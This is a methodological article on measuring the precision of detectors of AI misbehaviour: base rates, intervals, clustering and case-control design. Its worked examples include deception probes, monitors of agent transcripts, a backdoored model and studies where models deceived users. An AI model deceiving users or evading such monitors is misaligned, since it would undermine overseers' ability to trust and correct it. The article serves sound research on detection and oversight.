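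The PPV also depends on whether it is calculated per call or per episode. Episodes that never leaked had a median of 23 scored calls. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 5% of calls, about 69% of these episodes would contain at least one, and Raghav observed 59%. The base rate changes even more, because the 38 leaks came from 38 of 89 episodes, or 43%. From these counts, slightly more than half of the episodes with an alarm leaked, so the same probe at the same threshold has a PPV of 24% per call and over 50% per episode. A company that sends single calls to a reviewer needs the per-call figure, and one that halts the agent at the first alarm needs the per-episode figure.

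Raghav also tried a much stricter threshold for halting, which stopped about one innocent episode in twenty. The probe then caught 21% of leaking calls, down from 82%, but it flagged only 0.1% of calls in innocent episodes, down from 5.5%, so the stricter threshold greatly improved the likelihood ratio in this case. Raghav chose this threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off. With a threshold chosen on the training episodes instead, the probe flagged 29% of innocent test episodes.

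Another way to raise the PPV is to require a second detector to agree. If the two detectors make independent errors within cases and within controls, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two detectors that each have a ratio of 12 would have a combined ratio of 144, which gives a PPV of about 13% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. But detectors that read the same input may not make independent errors. Raghav paired the probe with text-based detectors that read the same conversation. At the same limit on halted innocent episodes, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10.

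### Thresholds set as percentiles

A team without labels can set a threshold by taking a percentile of the scores in a reference collection of transcripts. A cut at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of those transcripts, even if none of them contains misbehaviour.

Suppose the collection has a million transcripts and 1 in 100,000 is a case. The cut flags 10,000 transcripts, but the collection contains only 10 cases, so at most 0.1% of the flags are right, even if the feature ranks every case at the top. In general, if a detector flags a share $q$ of all transcripts, its PPV cannot exceed $\pi/q$, where $\pi$ is the base rate.

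The same limit applies to alarm rates from live systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's defence against attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The defence includes linear probes and refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or 1 exchange in 2,000. If 1 exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt, at most 2% of those refusals would be correct, but all of them could be correct if real attempts were as common as refusals.

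An alarm rate is also a poor substitute for a base rate. OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its own internal coding transcripts for five months, and IT Brief UK reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff who were deliberately testing the system. That number includes any false alarms and leaves out any misbehaviour that the monitor missed. With known error rates, a team could correct for both:

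$$\pi = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

When cases are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the FPR. The invented feature would flag 5.00% of a stream with no cases and 5.06% of a stream where 1 transcript in 1,000 is a case. In the second stream, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the team's FPR estimate would shift the estimated base rate by almost twice the true base rate.

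Percentiles can also fail to carry over to new data. Gao set thresholds for monitors that predict whether an agent will carry out planted instructions, aiming to keep false alarms below 10%. On the test tasks, the two main activation-based monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

### How to report a base rate

A report of a base rate should include the population, the sampling period, the prompts, the count and an interval. For example, a company might report that it randomly sampled 40,000 coding sessions from paying customers' own requests in March and found 12 cases. That is 0.03%, with a 95% interval from about 0.016% to 0.052%. The invented feature's PPV would then be between about 0.2% and 0.6%. This assumes that the labels are right, and 12 false labels among the 40,000 sessions could account for all the cases.

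The interval matters most when the count is small or zero. Zhang and colleagues' rate of 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro has an interval from about 21% to 29%. Claude Opus 5 had no cases in 472 verdicts, but a model with a true rate of 0.6% would also have none in about one sample of that size in twenty.

Readers also need the number of transcripts without a verdict, so they can see how much those transcripts could change the rate. The judge reached a clear verdict on 405 of GPT-6 Astra's 477 transcripts and called 7 of those 405 deceptive, which is 1.7%. Including the other 72 would put the rate between 1.5%, if they were all honest, and 16.6%, if they were all deceptive. Both extremes are unlikely.

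Small edits to the prompts can change a base rate a lot. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after an official-looking notice at the start. When they delayed the notice by two turns, the model deceived the user in 12 of 23 runs. Because they had chosen tasks where deception had already occurred, the rate might have dropped somewhat even if they had rerun the tasks unchanged.

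Often nobody knows the base rate in ordinary use. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, and separately for kinds of request where the rates differ. Its worked example is a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of interventions are correct. If 0.1% are attacks, precision drops to 8.3%, and the defence would have to cut its false-alarm rate tenfold to bring it back to 47.4%. Checking only high-value actions, such as large transfers, could also raise precision if attacks make up a larger share of them.

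## How many cases and controls are enough, and what counts as one?

The number of cases and controls needed depends on the claim. Suppose a feature fires in 6 of 10 cases and 5 of 100 controls. If the feature were unrelated to misbehaviour, a difference at least this large would occur about four times in 100,000. Ten cases are therefore enough to show an association, if the team named the feature in advance instead of finding it among thousands. But they are far too few to estimate precisely what share of cases an alarm would catch (the TPR), since the data are compatible with anything from 26% to 88%.

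Both conclusions also require the ten cases to be separate observations. If a model produced all ten from the same prompt, even the association is in doubt.

### Intervals for a rate

The range from 26% to 88% is an exact binomial interval. If a feature fires in $k$ of $n$ independent transcripts, the 95% interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025,$$

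and $X$ is the number of firings in $n$ transcripts. At the lower limit, a count as high as $k$ would be a 1-in-40 surprise, and at the upper limit, so would a count as low as $k$. For the invented feature, 60 of 100 cases gives a TPR between 50% and 70%, and 50 of 1,000 controls gives an FPR between 3.7% and 6.5%. The AgentDecept probe for false claims caught 7 of 37 cases at its strictest threshold, so its TPR of 19% has an interval from 8% to 35%.

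A count of zero has a simple shortcut, the rule of three. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no events in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no serious injuries to blood vessels. They applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from such an injury. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

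A feature that raises no false alarms in 100 controls could therefore have an FPR as high as about 3%. This is the rule's one-sided limit; the exact two-sided interval extends to 3.6%. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 controls with no false alarms.

Finding no false positives among 100 controls is compatible with an FPR of zero, 0.1% or 3%. When misbehaviour is rare, these rates give very different PPVs. With a TPR of 60% and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the PPV is 100% at an FPR of zero, 38% at 0.1% and 2% at 3%.

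The 3% is a cautious upper limit, not the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a limit in a later calculation or decision can backfire. It recommends a Bayesian approach, which expresses prior knowledge as a probability distribution, updates it with the data and uses the whole updated distribution in later calculations. A team without a defensible prior can at least report the PPV for several FPRs within the interval.

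The $3/n$ rule also applies to missed cases. The AgentDecept probe caught all 37 cases at a 5% false positive rate, but it could still miss up to about 8% of cases. The rule is too crude for a feature that fired in five out of five incidents, where the exact formula gives a miss rate of up to 45%.

### The precision of an AUROC

An AUROC depends on both groups at once, and every case takes part in many case-control pairs, so the number of pairs greatly overstates the amount of information. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave the standard error that allows for this. With $\theta$ the AUROC, $n_1$ cases and $n_0$ controls,

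$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_1 n_0}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random cases both score higher than one random control, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random case scores higher than two random controls. Researchers can estimate both from their data. For planning a study, Hanley and McNeil offer an approximation that needs only the expected AUROC:

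$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}.$$

At an AUROC of 0.9, these give $Q_1 \approx 0.818$ and $Q_2 \approx 0.853$. With 20 cases and 1,000 controls, the standard error is 0.046. With 27 of each it is 0.044, so 54 transcripts give a slightly more precise estimate of the AUROC than 1,020 do. With 20 cases, even unlimited controls would leave the standard error at 0.046, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the cases.

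This comparison partly reflects the approximation, which assumes exponentially distributed scores and so attributes most of the uncertainty to the cases. The assumption hardly matters when the groups are equal in size, but it does when they are very unequal. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, 20 cases with 1,000 controls would give a standard error of 0.034, about the same as 40 cases with 40 controls. Adding controls would then help more than the approximation implies, but with 20 cases the standard error could not fall below 0.033.

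The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate also fails when the AUROC is close to 1. The AgentDecept probe's AUROC of 0.979, from 37 cases and 295 controls, would have an interval from 0.946 to 1.012, but an AUROC can't exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval in this situation.

Comparing two AUROCs takes more data than estimating one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a study needs 176 cases and 176 controls for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.825 and 0.90, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Those numbers apply when each method is tested on a separate sample. A team that compares a feature with a text-only classifier will normally run both on the same transcripts, which tends to make the two AUROCs positively correlated. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves*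 (1983) gives a correction for this correlation, and applying it reduces the uncertainty about the difference.

### How many controls per case?

Cases are usually scarce and controls plentiful, so teams need to know when to stop adding controls. Take a difference in mean activation between $n$ cases and $rn$ controls, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both groups. The variance of the difference is

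$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{rn} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{r+1}{r}.$$

With $n$ cases, $r$ independent controls per case and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both groups, the difference between the case and control means has variance $(1 + 1/r)\sigma^2/n$. Unlimited controls would reduce this to $\sigma^2/n$, so $r$ controls per case achieve a fraction $r/(r+1)$ of the attainable efficiency. One control per case gives 50%, four give 80% and ten give 91%. Going from ten to 100 adds only about eight percentage points.

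This formula can badly understate the value of controls when the feature seldom fires in them. The table below compares the formula's values with the efficiency for the invented feature's odds ratio, calculated for 100 cases using the standard error from the four cell counts.

| Controls per case | $r/(r+1)$ | Efficiency for the invented odds ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 44% |
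| 10 | 91% | 66% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% |

With 100 controls, the feature fires in only about five of them, and most of the uncertainty comes from that small count. Ten controls per case is still well short of the maximum.

Neither column applies to the FPR, which depends only on controls. With 20 cases, collecting 3,000 controls does little to make the mean difference more precise, but a team needs all 3,000 to claim that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 transcripts.

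### Many outputs from one prompt

Outputs from the same prompt share its topic, wording and pressures, so they are likely to resemble one another in whether the feature fires. A team that has found ten prompts on which a model lies can easily sample each one ten times and report 100 cases, but this would be pseudoreplication, the usual name for treating repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, reviews the statistical literature on this problem.

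The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the damage with the design effect. For clusters of $m$ observations each,

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. If $\rho = 0$, every output counts in full. If $\rho = 1$, all outputs from a prompt agree and each prompt counts once.

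For 100 cases from ten prompts with $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ and the effective sample size is about 18. If the feature fired in 60 of the 100, the interval for its TPR would run from about 37% to 83%, rather than the 50% to 70% expected if the cases were independent. Sampling each prompt 1,000 times would produce 10,000 cases but an effective sample size of only about 20. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by $\rho$, so increasing it further requires more prompts.

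*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to chance in each answer. Sampling more answers to the same questions reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

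Clustering is strong in some real datasets and weak in others. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones on three tests of Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large. This made the variance about nine times as large, so the questions provided about as much information as one ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Researchers therefore have to estimate the correlation within clusters from their own data. Miller also recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

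Sampling at temperature zero makes the problem worse. The model nearly always picks its most likely next token, so repeated runs can produce exact duplicates, which add no evidence about a feature. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 such runs yielded only 80 distinct completions.

Kish's formula applies when each prompt contributes only cases or only controls. The calculation changes when matched cases and controls come from the same prompt, because comparing them removes much of what that prompt's outputs share.

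### Resampling and splitting by cluster

A convenient way to get an interval from clustered data is the cluster bootstrap. With ten prompts, it works as follows.

1. Draw ten prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take every transcript from each drawn prompt, as many times as the prompt was drawn.
3. Recalculate the statistic, whether it is a TPR, an odds ratio or an AUROC.
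4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

An ordinary bootstrap instead draws single transcripts, treating them as independent. If the feature fires in all ten outputs from six of the prompts and in none from the other four, the ordinary bootstrap gives a TPR interval of about 50% to 70%. The cluster bootstrap gives 30% to 90%, close to the exact interval for six out of ten, because the team effectively has only ten independent observations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, implements the cluster version for repeated samples of one question and for questions that share a passage.

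Resampling by cluster needs a reasonable number of clusters, and it fails when the outcomes don't vary. If no control raised a false alarm, no resample will contain one, and the interval will run from zero to zero. The rule of three still works, but the safe sample size to use is the number of prompts. If the outputs from each prompt either all raise a false alarm or all don't, 3,000 controls without a false alarm, drawn from 30 prompts, establish only that the FPR is below about 10%.

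Clustered standard errors like Miller's don't solve the small-sample problem because they rely on averages being approximately normally distributed. *Position* (2025) argues against using that approximation with fewer than a few hundred datapoints and reports that it fails for clustered questions as well. Many collections of real misbehaviour have fewer datapoints than that.

A team should use the same clusters to divide its data into training and test sets. If it splits 1,000 transcripts from ten prompts at random, every prompt will almost certainly appear in both sets. If the prompt about a missed deadline usually produces lies, a probe could learn to identify that prompt and score well on the test set without detecting deception. Keeping all transcripts from a scenario in the same set prevents this.

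The right cluster may be larger than a prompt. AgentDecept's extra training dialogues came from only 12 templates, and dialogues from one template may share a plot even when their wording differs. In the leak experiment described earlier, 1,825 calls came from 89 episodes, so an interval for that probe's FPR should be computed by resampling episodes, not calls.

### A worked example: Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes

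Bajwa and Poesio's deception experiments illustrate most of these points, because the paper reports how each dataset was built and how many rows it has. The training data started from 306 true facts. For each fact, they wrote a system prompt saying that the assistant was honest or deceptive, added a user's request for a fact, and inserted the true fact as the assistant's reply. They cut off the reply's last five words so that it could still continue truthfully or falsely. The honest and deceptive versions in each pair differ only in the system prompt. The probe uses activations only from the truncated reply, so it can't simply detect the word "deceptive" in the prompt.

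Bajwa and Poesio held out 20% of the facts, or about 61, for testing. They also kept pairs together during the cross-validation that chose the layer. Both steps correctly treat the fact as the unit. But if all the pairs use the two system prompts in the published example, the data cover 306 facts with only one instruction to deceive.

On the held-out facts, three of the five probes had an AUROC of 1.000 with a bootstrap interval from 1.00 to 1.00. The interval has no width because resampling perfectly separated data always yields perfectly separated data. For these probes, the deceptive member scored higher on all 61 facts, but by the rule of three, that result is still compatible with the opposite order on about 5% of new facts.

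Two more datasets tested whether the probes worked on other kinds of deception. AI Liar has 54 rows from 27 scenarios, each of which supplies one honest and one deceptive example with the same answer. In one scenario, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and only the system prompt determines whether that is true. Roleplaying has 742 rows from 371 scenarios, and its honest and deceptive answers differ. For example, a student who missed a deadline through poor planning either admits it to the teacher or invents a grandmother's surgery.

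| Probe | AI Liar AUROC (95% interval) | Roleplaying AUROC (95% interval) | Roleplaying TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Difference of means, averaged over tokens | 0.992 (0.97–1.00) | 0.654 (0.61–0.69) | 1.6% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 (0.70–0.93) | 0.554 (0.51–0.60) | 1.1% |
| Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 0.974 (0.93–1.00) | 0.706 (0.67–0.74) | 7.8% |

Bajwa and Poesio don't state whether their bootstrap drew rows or scenarios. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which assumes independent rows, gives 0.70 to 0.93 for the last-token probe on AI Liar and 0.67 to 0.74 for the best probe on Roleplaying. Both match the published intervals exactly, so the bootstrap may have drawn rows separately, or the pairing may have made little difference. If it did draw rows, the published intervals are probably wider than necessary, because resampling whole pairs gives a narrower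 interval when the honest and deceptive members of a pair tend to score high or low together.

The gap in scores between the two datasets is far larger than the width of either interval. The difference-of-means probe in the table had an interval of 0.97 to 1.00 on AI Liar but scored only 0.654 on Roleplaying. An interval describes what might happen with more scenarios of the same kind, and 27 or 371 scenarios from one collection are still a single example of a kind of deception. Bajwa and Poesio also report an AUROC for the two sets combined, but Roleplaying supplies 93% of the rows, so the best probe's combined score of 0.722 is close to its Roleplaying score despite its 0.974 on AI Liar.

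### Why 100 controls are too few for a 1% FPR

Bajwa and Poesio do not report the TPR at 1% FPR for datasets with fewer than 100 controls. This rule is limited but sensible. AI Liar has 27 controls, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of 3.7%, and no threshold can give a measured FPR between zero and 3.7%.

Although 100 controls make it possible to observe a 1% rate, they measure it poorly because the estimate rests on one flagged transcript. These are the exact intervals for a threshold fixed in advance that flags exactly 1% of new controls.

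| Controls | False alarms | 95% interval for the FPR |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The AgentDecept probe's TPR rose from 19% to 100% as its FPR went from 1% to 5%. With 100 controls, the interval around a measured FPR of 1% covers that whole FPR range, so the reported "TPR at 1% FPR" could be almost any number in a case like this.

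Choosing the threshold on the same 100 controls adds the bias described earlier. The lowest threshold that flags at most one of them has an expected FPR of about 2% on new controls, twice the reported rate.

Roleplaying has 371 controls, well above the cut-off of 100, but a 1% FPR still allows only three false alarms, for which the exact interval is 0.2% to 2.3%. The best probe's TPR of 7.8% corresponds to 29 of 371 cases and has an interval of about 5% to 11%, which doesn't account for uncertainty in the threshold. The published tables give intervals for the AUROC but not for the TPR, which needs them more. The conclusion still holds in this example, because a probe that misses about nine in ten lies is a poor alarm at either end of the interval.

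Ordinary conversations are an easy source of additional controls. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set their threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on chat data unrelated to deception, and their probe then caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Thousands of chats can fix such a threshold precisely, but the same false positive rate may not hold on other kinds of data.

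### One checkpoint is one subject

Bajwa and Poesio's probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on the Roleplaying dataset, which they took from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose logistic-regression probe had reached 0.964. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while Bajwa and Poesio used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and consider the difference in size a plausible explanation for the lower score. They may be right, but comparing two models can't establish this, because the models and the probes' training also differ in other ways. In another study they cite, a probe for high-stakes conversations improved only from 0.887 on an 8B model to 0.916 on a 70B one.

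A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights. Its outputs and the feature all come from those weights, just as a patient's blood samples all come from one body. A million transcripts from one checkpoint can show precisely how a feature behaves in that checkpoint across the sampled prompts. For a claim about language models in general, however, they count as one subject, which gives no information about how much models differ. Several fine-tuned versions of the same base model count as more than one subject, but because they share an origin, ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated models.

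What counts as one observation depends on the population the claim covers. A company that monitors a single deployed model can count each independent scenario as one observation, though it has to test again after an update. If the claim is that deception features predict lying "in language models", each model has to count as one observation.

*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much clustering by model can matter. The study measured misbehaviour in 1,272 conversations with 14 models, though it did not examine activations. Unsafe answers were more common when the user's questions leaned towards a mistaken belief about treatment (14.4%) than when they leaned towards the medical evidence (5.1%). Treating the conversations as independent gave an odds ratio of 3.14, with an interval from 2.07 to 4.78.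 Allowing for clustering by model and adjusting for conversation format gave almost the same odds ratio, 3.04, but an interval from 1.32 to 7.01. That interval is twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, which is about the widening expected from losing three quarters of the conversations. Unsafe rates ranged from 0.8% to 36.8% across the models.

Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because standard corrections for clustering tend to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. They note that with 11 to 20 models, a test that should have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Few interpretability studies have examined even 11 models, partly because each model needs its own probe or SAE.

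## How do model-generated cases differ from cases in human case-control studies?

A medical case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who don't by counting how many in each group had some earlier exposure, such as smoking. In a study of an interpretability feature, misbehaviour takes the place of the disease and the feature's firing takes the place of the exposure. The same formulas apply, but a model's outputs differ from patients in ways that affect how researchers should collect and analyse the data.

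### The 1950 smoking study

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) is the best-known early case-control study. Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales had risen from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, and smoking was one suspected cause. Twenty London hospitals notified the researchers of patients with certain cancers. Interviewers asked each lung cancer patient about smoking, then asked the same questions of a patient without cancer who was of the same sex, in the same five-year age group and usually in the same hospital.

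The study compared 709 cases with 709 controls. Among the men, 2 of 649 cases and 27 of 649 controls had never smoked regularly, which gives an odds ratio of 14.0. San Jose State University's *KEY (Case-Control Studies)* reports an exact 95% interval of 3.5 to 122.2. The interval is so wide because only two of the male cases had never smoked regularly.

In *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies* (1956), the statistician Jerome Cornfield restated an argument for this design that he had first made in 1951. The risk of getting a particular disease in a given year is small, so a study that follows healthy people has to observe a great many of them, usually for several years. Following 100,000 men over 40 for a year might find only 50 to 75 new lung cancers. A study that starts from the cases avoids spending most of its effort on people who never fall ill.

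The odds ratio can stand in for the risk ratio only when cases are rare enough. Cornfield's precise condition is that the base rate must be small relative to both the FPR and $1-\text{FPR}$. This held for smoking, since about 96% of the male controls smoked, 4% didn't, and lung cancer was far rarer than either. It can fail for a good feature, whose FPR is tiny. With a TPR of 60%, an FPR of 0.1% and a base rate of 1%, the odds ratio is about 1,500 but the risk ratio is only 213.

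Selection bias arises when the chance of entering the study depends on the exposure. To avoid it, researchers should take controls from the population that produced the cases, so that any control who had developed the disease would have entered the study as a case. Mantel and Haenszel (1959) note that the right source of controls is not obvious when a disease occurs sporadically. Doll and Hill used hospital patients with other diseases as controls. If those diseases had been associated with unusually light smoking, the comparison would have exaggerated the association between smoking and lung cancer. They therefore compared smoking habits across five groups of these diseases and found no significant difference.

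Recall bias arises when cases and controls remember or report the exposure differently. Patients with chest symptoms might have exaggerated how much they smoked. The interviewers might also have recorded more smoking for lung patients, because they nearly always knew the diagnosis. However, they had interviewed 209 patients whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. Those patients' smoking histories resembled those of the other patients and differed sharply from those of the real lung cancer patients, so the interviewers' expectations could not explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. A study that followed more than 30,000 British doctors later confirmed the link, as *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors* recounts.

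### What changes when a model produces the cases

| | Smoking study | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Each patient has one history | Researchers can run the same prompt many times |
| Circumstances | Researchers cannot assign people to smoke | Researchers can assign prompts at random |
| Base rate | Needs data from outside the study | A random sample of all outputs measures it |
| Exposure | Depends on memory and honesty | Software records the activations |
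| Diagnosis | Hospitals make it anyway | A judge or reviewer has to label each output |
| Origin of cases | The disease arose without the researchers | Researchers often induce the misbehaviour |

The clearest advantage of model-generated cases is that a company can estimate the base rate of misbehaviour by labelling a random sample of outputs from its logs. Doll and Hill had no sample of the general population when they estimated how the risk of lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. They had to assume that their London patients without lung cancer had the same smoking habits as other Londoners, and they stressed that the resulting ratios were only roughly proportional to the real risks.

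With random assignment, a team can also answer questions that the smoking study couldn't. For example, it could add a tight deadline to a randomly chosen half of its tasks and see whether the model lies more often on them. This would test the effect of the deadline but not the effect of the feature, which the team has only observed.

Activations aren't subject to recall bias, but the researchers who read them can introduce the same bias as an interviewer. A researcher who knows which transcripts are cases might choose the layer, threshold or span of tokens that makes the cases stand out. Mislabelled transcripts can provide a check, as misdiagnosed patients do in human studies. If a judge labels some transcripts as deceptive and careful reviewers overturn the label, the feature's readings on those transcripts should resemble its readings on other controls. If they resemble its readings on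 cases instead, the feature probably tracks whatever misled the judge.

### Elicited and spontaneous cases

The cancer cases in the smoking study arose without the researchers' involvement, whereas researchers who study model misbehaviour usually have to induce it. Current chat models seldom deceive people without encouragement, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe fictional scenarios as a common workaround in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, although role-played deception may not count as deception. Other researchers instruct the model to lie, prefill its reply with a lie they wrote, or fine-tune it to misbehave.

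Each of these methods leaves its own trace in the activations, and a feature may detect that trace instead of the misbehaviour. Smith and colleagues mention a model that other researchers fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. On that model's outputs, a feature for the name "Alice" would separate wrong answers from right ones perfectly. Bajwa and Poesio's training pairs differed only in the system prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the after-effects of an instruction.

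Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, also note that a model's activations may differ between a lie it generates itself and a lie that someone else wrote. They therefore had the model under study write both a truthful and a deceptive response to each prompt. A judge verified both responses for about 90% of the prompts. They acknowledge that these lies are still not natural, because special prompts elicited them. AgentDecept is further removed from a model's own natural lies, since its probes use one model's activations on transcripts that another model wrote.

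Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of case in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt contained a scenario and a true fact, and the user asked about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also instructed the model to be honest or deceive, and this instruction determined the label. In the spontaneous set, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction, and a judge labelled the responses. Luikham trained logistic-regression probes on each set and tested them on both.

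| Training cases | Test cases | Tokens read in training / test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Instructed | Instructed | Response / response | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | Response / response | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | Response / response | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | Last prompt token / response | 0.918 |

The perfect score on instructed cases is a poor guide to performance on spontaneous ones, where the probe trained on instructed cases scored 0.918. That figure may be slightly optimistic, because it is the best result among several choices of tokens. Performance dropped far more for probes that had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. The one trained on instructed cases recognised 99.5% of honest spontaneous responses but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

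Luikham suggests that probes trained on spontaneous deception generalise better either because it leaves subtler traces or because the judge's noisier labels made the probes less likely to rely on quirks of one setting. The experiment covers one model and doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, results from instructed cases show how well a probe detects instructed deception, and someone would need to repeat the test on spontaneous cases to find out whether it detects those too.

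### Making rare cases more common

A team that wants spontaneous cases may need an enormous number of outputs. If misbehaviour occurs once in 10,000 outputs, collecting 100 cases takes about a million. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) offers a shortcut for misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning or other late training. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The method compares the logits of the model before and after the training and exaggerates the change:

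$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}}), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

In one experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user said they had "had enough" of their husband and asked what to do, about 1 in 10,000 of the model's answers was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to 1 in 30, so about 3,000 outputs would supply 100 cases. In another experiment, a model with a planted backdoor produced its hidden phrase without the trigger in 1 of 5,000 outputs, and amplification with $\alpha = 1$ raised this to 1 in 50.

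Amplification also changes which outputs the team samples. At the standard sampling temperature of 1, the formula gives each token a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{after}} \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If training tripled a token's probability, amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ multiplies its weight by a further $3^{0.3} \approx 1.39$. Ten such tokens in a row multiply the weight of the passage by 27 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Misbehaviour that was equally likely before and after training gets no boost. The amplified cases therefore over-represent whatever the training changed most, so they are not a random sample of the cases that users would meet.

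The base rate in the amplified sample can't be used to estimate the ordinary base rate. Goodfire describes the method as a way to find undesired behaviours, not to measure their prevalence. The TPR may also change, because the feature could fire more or less often in amplified cases than in ordinary ones. In principle, a team could correct for this by weighting each output by its ordinary probability divided by its amplified probability, since both are known. But in long outputs these ratios multiply across hundreds of tokens, so a few transcripts end up with nearly all the weight. A safer plan is to use amplified outputs to find a feature and choose its threshold, then test it on ordinary outputs. During the search, the team should amplify the controls as well, because otherwise the feature may merely detect amplification.

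### Choosing controls

For a model, the population that produced the cases is the same checkpoint run with the same kind of prompts, tools and sampling settings. Researchers often take controls from everyday chat instead, because it is plentiful and almost certainly free of misbehaviour. This can make a feature with no predictive value appear to predict misbehaviour very well.

Suppose a model lies in some office tasks that put it under pressure, and a feature responds to the pressure. The feature fires in 60% of transcripts from these tasks, whether or not the model lies, and in 1% of everyday chats. The odds ratio for lying is 148.5 when the controls are chats, as in the earlier small-talk example, and 1 when the controls are honest transcripts from the same tasks. Mixing the two kinds of control hides this difference. With 900 chats and 100 honest office transcripts, the pooled false positive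 rate is 6.9% and the odds ratio is about 20.

A report should therefore keep at least these types of control apart and give an FPR for each, at the same threshold:

1. Well-behaved outputs from the same prompts as the cases, which share their topic and pressure.
2. Well-behaved outputs from the same elicitation method. If the cases come from a model fine-tuned on bad advice, these come from a copy fine-tuned on good advice. If the cases are role-played liars, these are role-played honest characters.
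3. Honest mistakes and openly reported failures, which may contain the same error messages and apologies as the cases.
4. Harmless text about misbehaviour, such as a detective story or advice on spotting scams.
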